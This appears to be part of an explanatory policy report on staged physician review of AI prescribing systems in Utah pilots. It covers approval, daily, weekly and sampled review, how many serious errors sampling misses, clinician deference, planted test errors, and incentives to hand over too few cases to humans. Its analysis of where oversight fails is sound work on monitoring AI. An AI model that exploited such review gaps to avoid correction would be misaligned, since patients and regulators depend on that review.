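| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Any mistake visible in the patient's file, before it does harm | Reactions that appear only during treatment, and facts missing from the file |
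| A further stage covering 500 patients | A physician reviews decisions daily, after the system has issued them | The same visible mistakes, in time to correct the treatment | Harm that occurs before the review |
| After that | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Mistakes that recur often | Most rare or isolated mistakes |

If the system made mistakes in 5% of prescriptions, the first 100 would almost certainly include some. If only one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, the first 100 would have about a 90% chance of including none. If the physician later sampled 10% of prescriptions, the system would issue an average of 10,000 before the physician found a serious mistake, and nine other serious mistakes would have gone unreviewed.

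All three stages examine prescriptions, so they would miss patients whom the system wrongly turned away. The company's reports to the state on cases that the system stopped or passed to a human could help find these patients.

Utah's own description, in the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, has a stricter first stage but less frequent reviews later. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A pilot can advance only if physicians and the system agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed no "hard stop", a rule that excludes certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. Physicians then review decisions weekly rather than daily. In the last stage, audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. A critical failure brings back full review.

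Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Like approval, agreement could mean that the recommendations were good or that the clinicians deferred to them. Two physicians who decide separately are a better check than one, unless both see the system's recommendation first and defer to it. Planted errors would again help to distinguish good recommendations from deference.

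Good performance on one kind of case may not carry over to another. In a separate Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medications. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a clinician still had to authorise every request and the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

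A company that wants to save physicians' time could also make its system hand over too few cases. Utah requires companies to treat a handover to a human as the system working correctly. It also writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases.

Critics still object to the later stages. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns of a path towards review that is "episodic rather than continuous". A draft Utah law, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), would count a review as meaningful only if a clinician judged the specific result before it reached the patient. Only the first stage of the acne pilot could meet that definition. Systems without such a review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla Health has.

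The draft also excludes reviews by clinicians who have too many results to judge or too little time. A physician who approved hundreds of prescriptions without reading them would not meet the standard. Anthropic goes further and advises against requiring people to approve every action, because experienced users of its coding agent supervise by watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that this may work less well where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, as it often does in medicine.
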